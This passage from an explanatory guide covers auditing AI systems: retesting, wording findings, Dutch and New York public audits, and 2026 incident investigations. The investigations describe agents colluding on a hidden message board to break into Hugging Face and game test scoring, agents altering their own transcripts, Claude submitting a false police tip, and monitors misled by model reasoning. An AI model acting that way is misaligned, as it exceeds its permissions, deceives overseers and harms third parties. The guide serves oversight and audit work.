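### When to test again

The insurer can schedule new tests by the calendar, after particular changes, or continuously.

Testing on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, so it can catch slow drift and unannounced updates, but an annual test may catch them 11 months late. Testing after each change puts the effort where the risk is highest. However, somebody has to report the change, and managers who want to avoid a test may call it minor. Continuous testing avoids both the delay and the reliance on reporting, but it usually depends on automatic grading and produces more false alarms.

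A combination suits the claims assistant:

| What happens | What the insurer tests |
|---|---|
| A new model version | The 290-claim comparison before release, then planted errors to see whether reviewers catch the new model's mistakes |
| A new prompt, filter or tool | The fixed test set, plus claims that the change is meant to affect |
| A new policy wording | Claims under the changed clause |
| An alarm on the control chart | The fixed set again, then recent production claims if the result persists |
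| A new kind of claim, such as the first major flood | A separate sample of those claims |
| No known change for a year | A blind review of randomly chosen refusals |

The insurer also has to decide when to stop the system after a bad result. In one COSO example, a forecasting team retrains its model or returns to an earlier version after errors exceed the tolerance in two consecutive periods. Waiting for a second period avoids reacting to chance. The claims assistant would process 80,000 claims in two monthly periods, so errors far above the tolerance should lead to manual review at once.

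Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

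The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, but a system that prices health insurance would be. If that system's provider had planned for a model update and documented its limits, the update might not be a substantial modification. If the insurer replaced the model on its own initiative and the system no longer met the accuracy requirements, the replacement probably would be one. An auditor should compare the live system with the version that was originally assessed. If she compares it only with last month's version, small changes could add up to a large one without anyone asking whether the system has been substantially modified.

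### Wording the finding and the conclusion

The overwritten policy clause behind claim 3540 gives the auditor a finding about change control. This is the full, invented text:

| Part | Finding 1: unapproved changes to policy documents |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Someone other than the author approves each change to the policy documents before it goes live. No exceptions are allowed. |
| Condition | From 1 January to 30 September 2026, staff made 410 edits to the documents that the claims assistant searches. Thirteen went live without a second person's approval. One of them, on 12 May, overwrote clause 6.1 in version 7. |
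| Cause | The document store lets any editor save over a live version. The approval software covers the prompt and search settings but not the document store. |
| Effect | The insurer cannot show which wording the assistant received for 310 refusals under the old clause, including claim 3540. It may be unable to defend them if customers complain. The audit has not established that any of the 310 was wrong. |
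| Recommendation | By 31 January 2027, the head of claims should have live versions locked and require a second person to approve each new one. By 28 February, experienced handlers should reassess the 310 refusals against the customers' own policies, and the insurer should pay any valid claims. |

The cause has to be something managers can fix. "An employee overwrote the clause" would only repeat the condition, and would probably lead to a reminder email that leaves the document store unchanged. The statement of effect separates what the auditor knows from what might follow, so the board doesn't mistake 310 unexplained refusals for wrongful ones.

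The overall conclusion should be equally specific. "The claims assistant is accurate and well controlled" would leave the board to guess which system the auditor tested and against what standard. A better conclusion for the invented audit would be:

> From 6 July to 30 September 2026, the claims assistant used the vendor's 1 July model version with configurations C-44 and C-45. Handlers reviewed 313 randomly chosen refusals from this period and found two wrong. This gives 95% confidence that the error rate for refusals was below the board's tolerance of 2%. Control over changes to policy documents from 1 January to 30 September was unsatisfactory (finding 1). The audit did not test wrongful payments, claims from major floods or the vendor's own controls. The result for refusals does not apply to later models or configurations.

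The 313 refusals support a conclusion about the two configurations together. If C-45 went live ten days before the end and accounts for only 40 of them, finding no errors in those 40 would show only that its error rate is below about 7%. The auditor should report the number for each configuration, or test more refusals from C-45 if the insurer will keep using that one.

If the insurer replaces the model before the board meets in December, the auditor should report the change on the first page, along with the result of any comparison between the two versions. Without a comparison, the board has evidence of how the assistant performed until September, but not of how the version now assessing claims performs.

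## What published audits and incident investigations could establish

Internal audit reports usually go to the board in confidence, so outsiders can't see how well audits of AI systems work. Some related evidence is public. Government audit offices publish their reports, and in 2026 two AI developers disclosed what investigators found after models had acted on other organisations' systems. None of these cases is an internal audit in the IIA's sense, but like the invented insurer's auditor, the investigators had to decide what to compare a system with and what conclusions the surviving records could support.

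### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the national government's work, asked whether algorithms in use met a set of basic requirements. The government had no such set, so the Court wrote one, its audit framework, in 2021 after consulting many public bodies. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public auditors, explains that the Court also tested whether the framework was useful.

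For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms that affected many people or carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex algorithms from different policy areas.

| Result | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Met all the basic requirements | Matching traffic fines to number plates, judging medical fitness to drive, checking that benefit payments are regular |
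| IT general controls (such as those over access and changes) not in order | Awarding housing benefit, assessing state pension applications, granting COVID-19 support to businesses |
| Failed on several counts | Assessing passport photographs, checking whether foreign nationals are already registered, forecasting where crime will happen |

Six of the nine organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor can establish this without any log, because the organisation's failure to produce a list of those employees is the evidence. But she can't determine whether anyone misused the access without the missing records.

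The same limit applies to bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its passport photo algorithm and couldn't independently verify that it judged photographs correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination, but did not establish that it had. Finding out would have required photographs of many different people, with the correct judgement known for each. The police did not check their crime forecasts for bias either, so nobody could say whether the forecasts were fair. The fitness-to-drive system met every basic requirement, but that doesn't show how many drivers it misjudged.

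The Court found six of nine Dutch government algorithms deficient, but it deliberately picked risky ones, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate across government. Even if the nine had been chosen at random, six failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

Agencies consulted on the criteria did not necessarily accept the findings. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court's announcement of the results, calls the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", although the responsible state secretary had promised action. The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

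A missing access list has no obvious start date, so nobody can calculate how long these weaknesses went undetected. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports on a wider survey the Court carried out in 2024, which found that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, had not properly assessed about half of them for risks, and had listed only 5% in the official algorithm register. The survey covered different systems, so it doesn't show whether the six agencies fixed their problems, but it suggests that the government still lacked a usable inventory two years later.

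### New York City's law on hiring tools

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of a regulator, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit examined how well the department had enforced the city's Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The law applies to automated tools that substantially help or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent party test such a tool for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

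The criteria were therefore the law's requirements and the department's duty to enforce them. The most informative test was a form of reperformance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state auditors examined 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one. If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught about 6% of the total.

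The word "potential" matters because an employer that has published no bias test may be breaking the law or may not use a covered tool at all, and outsiders can't tell which. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller acknowledges that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed no AI use or posted no bias audit.

Complaints couldn't fill the gap, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Complaints were also handled poorly. The auditors rang the city's 311 hotline with test enquiries about hiring tools, according to a guide to the law by N'dure. An internal auditor could do the same, with little effort, to find out what happens to a complaint. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the overall verdict that enforcement was "ineffective",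 partly because the department's own compliance reviews were inaccurate.

The audit could not establish how many employers in the city use such tools, or whether any tool had discriminated against anyone. The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025, 29 months after the audited period began, so an early violation could have continued for more than two years before anyone reported it. The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them.

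Self-reporting seems to be a wider problem in the city. In August 2026, City & State (2026) covered a separate follow-up in which the Comptroller's office found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on AI governance. Some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

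The two public audits had too few records, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the investigators had more records than anyone could read.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Many of them communicated on an improvised message board and used it to coordinate an attack. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises examining the records.

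In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

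The researchers worked from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection was poor evidence of how many agents refused to join in, since agents that refused would leave fewer such signs. After the researchers noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the board and supplied 1,196, some of which the researchers already had.

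They then checked whether the new set was complete by comparing the two records, as the invented insurer's auditor did with the log and the vendor's bill. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts were missing a small part, they estimated that the set captured a little over 90% of the activity.

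With these records, investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' messages and reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. This corrected an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the test.

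Some questions stayed open because the agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented what the agent had run. All the alterations the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out a more skilful one, which would be harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they couldn't rule it out.

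The volume of transcripts caused a different kind of uncertainty. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 35 working years for all 1,300. The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One instance of the model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

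GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice because it was not independent. It made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no deliberate lies but doubted they would have detected any. Still, they could not have done the work in six days without AI, and they disclosed these problems in enough detail for a reader to discount the results accordingly.

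OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers took no payment but accepted computing credits worth an estimated $400,000. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgment calls. A commenter on the forum version objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then claimed credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

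That criticism is fair about the investigation's scope. The investigation gives good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it does not assess OpenAI's controls. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company released its own 37-page report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

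Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the attack accelerated. Detection looks much slower when measured from the first warning signs. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and one first gained administrator access to the shared system on 26 June. The investigation did not cover who at OpenAI knew about either event, or when.

### A false tip in a police inbox

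On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness statement about a real, unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one page had a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

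Neither Anthropic nor the police noticed at the time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Anthropic has said it informed the police once its technical review was complete. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

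Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the transcript, and that the police found the false tip in their own records after the company told them about it. No investigator had seen the email notification about the tip because a filter had marked it as spam.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers other unauthorised actions its models took on real systems. It describes four kinds, in which Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. That judgment may be right, but the police's spam filter and review rules, not any control at Anthropic, kept the harm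 small in Philadelphia.

The delay had much to do with the order in which Anthropic searched. After the summer's cybersecurity incidents, it reviewed old transcripts by apparent risk and left tests on ordinary web pages until last. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, from September, shows how hard such a search can be even for serious events. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It had left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR.

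Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing of similar or greater severity. Nineteen days after publishing that result, the company found the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because a false statement on a form is less severe than a break-in. An auditor who reads that a search "found nothing further" should check what kinds of incident the search was designed to find.

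A closer reading of the same records can also lead to a different conclusion. In July, Anthropic described its first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that view, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. The company's explanation that the model "appears to have only been producing example content" for the police form deserves the same caution.

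Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst break-in because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI's researchers had found a similar problem in GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable summaries.

### Missing records, unread records and unclear criteria

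| Case | Records available | What they could not settle | How long detection took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithms | What each agency could show about access, contracts and checks | Whether anyone had suffered discrimination or misuse of data | Unknown, since the weaknesses have no start date |
| New York hiring law | The department's reviews, employers' disclosures and test calls | How many employers used a tool without disclosing it | Up to 29 months |
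| OpenAI's agents | A message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Whether some tampering went unnoticed, and how well OpenAI's controls worked | Two days for the attack, about two months from the first message boards |
| Claude's police tip | Anthropic's transcript and the police's tip records | Why the model wrote the statement | 72 days |

Missing records were the main obstacle in the two public-sector cases. Agencies had no lists of who had access, and employers had published nothing for the department to read. The department's reviewers also missed problems that the Comptroller's team could find. The two developers had records, but most of the trouble there arose because nobody had read them in time.

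Unclear criteria contributed to at least two cases. The Dutch agencies had no common requirements before 2021. Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive". The company admitted that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and two people could easily disagree about whether a false witness statement is destructive. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which method they could use, and discussed at length how to get around them.

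Four cases are far too few to show which obstacle is most common, and they were not selected at random. Public auditors chose two of the subjects because they looked risky, and the other two became public because something went wrong. The detection times are probably shorter than is typical, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found. Much of the evidence also comes from the organisations concerned. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and attested that they were unredacted, and Anthropic searched its own files and rated the impact itself. The date of the police tip is more reliable, because the police hold their own record of it.

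### What an internal auditor could have found beforehand

An internal auditor could have found the Dutch problem in about a day by comparing the list of people with access to the algorithm against the personnel department's list of current employees. If nobody could produce the access list, that would itself have been a finding. In New York, an auditor could have had a second person redo 20 or 30 of the department's completed reviews without seeing the original results.

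At OpenAI, an auditor could have treated the isolation of the agents as a control and asked who had tested it, and what happened after agents began using unauthorised message boards in May. METR now urges AI companies to systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. Such a log would give internal audit an obvious place to start. However, it is easy to pick out the right control after an incident, and in June the auditor would have had many other controls to consider.

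A random sample of transcripts would probably have missed the police tip, as it would most rare events. If the test had produced 10,000 transcripts, a sample of 60 would have had a 0.6% chance of including the one with the tip. A list of every form the model had submitted to an outside website would have been much shorter, and a murder tip would have stood out on it. The list might also have prompted questions before July. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government form, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them.

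The insurer's cancellation agent, also a hypothetical example, needs a similar list. The insurer already requires a complete record before the agent can cancel a policy, but it has set no deadline for anyone to read that record. The auditor could propose that an employee outside the fraud team check every cancellation by the end of the next working day. At about 30 cancellations a month, the employee would check one or two a day. If the agent wrongly cancelled a family's policy, the family would be uninsured for a day or two instead of ten weeks.
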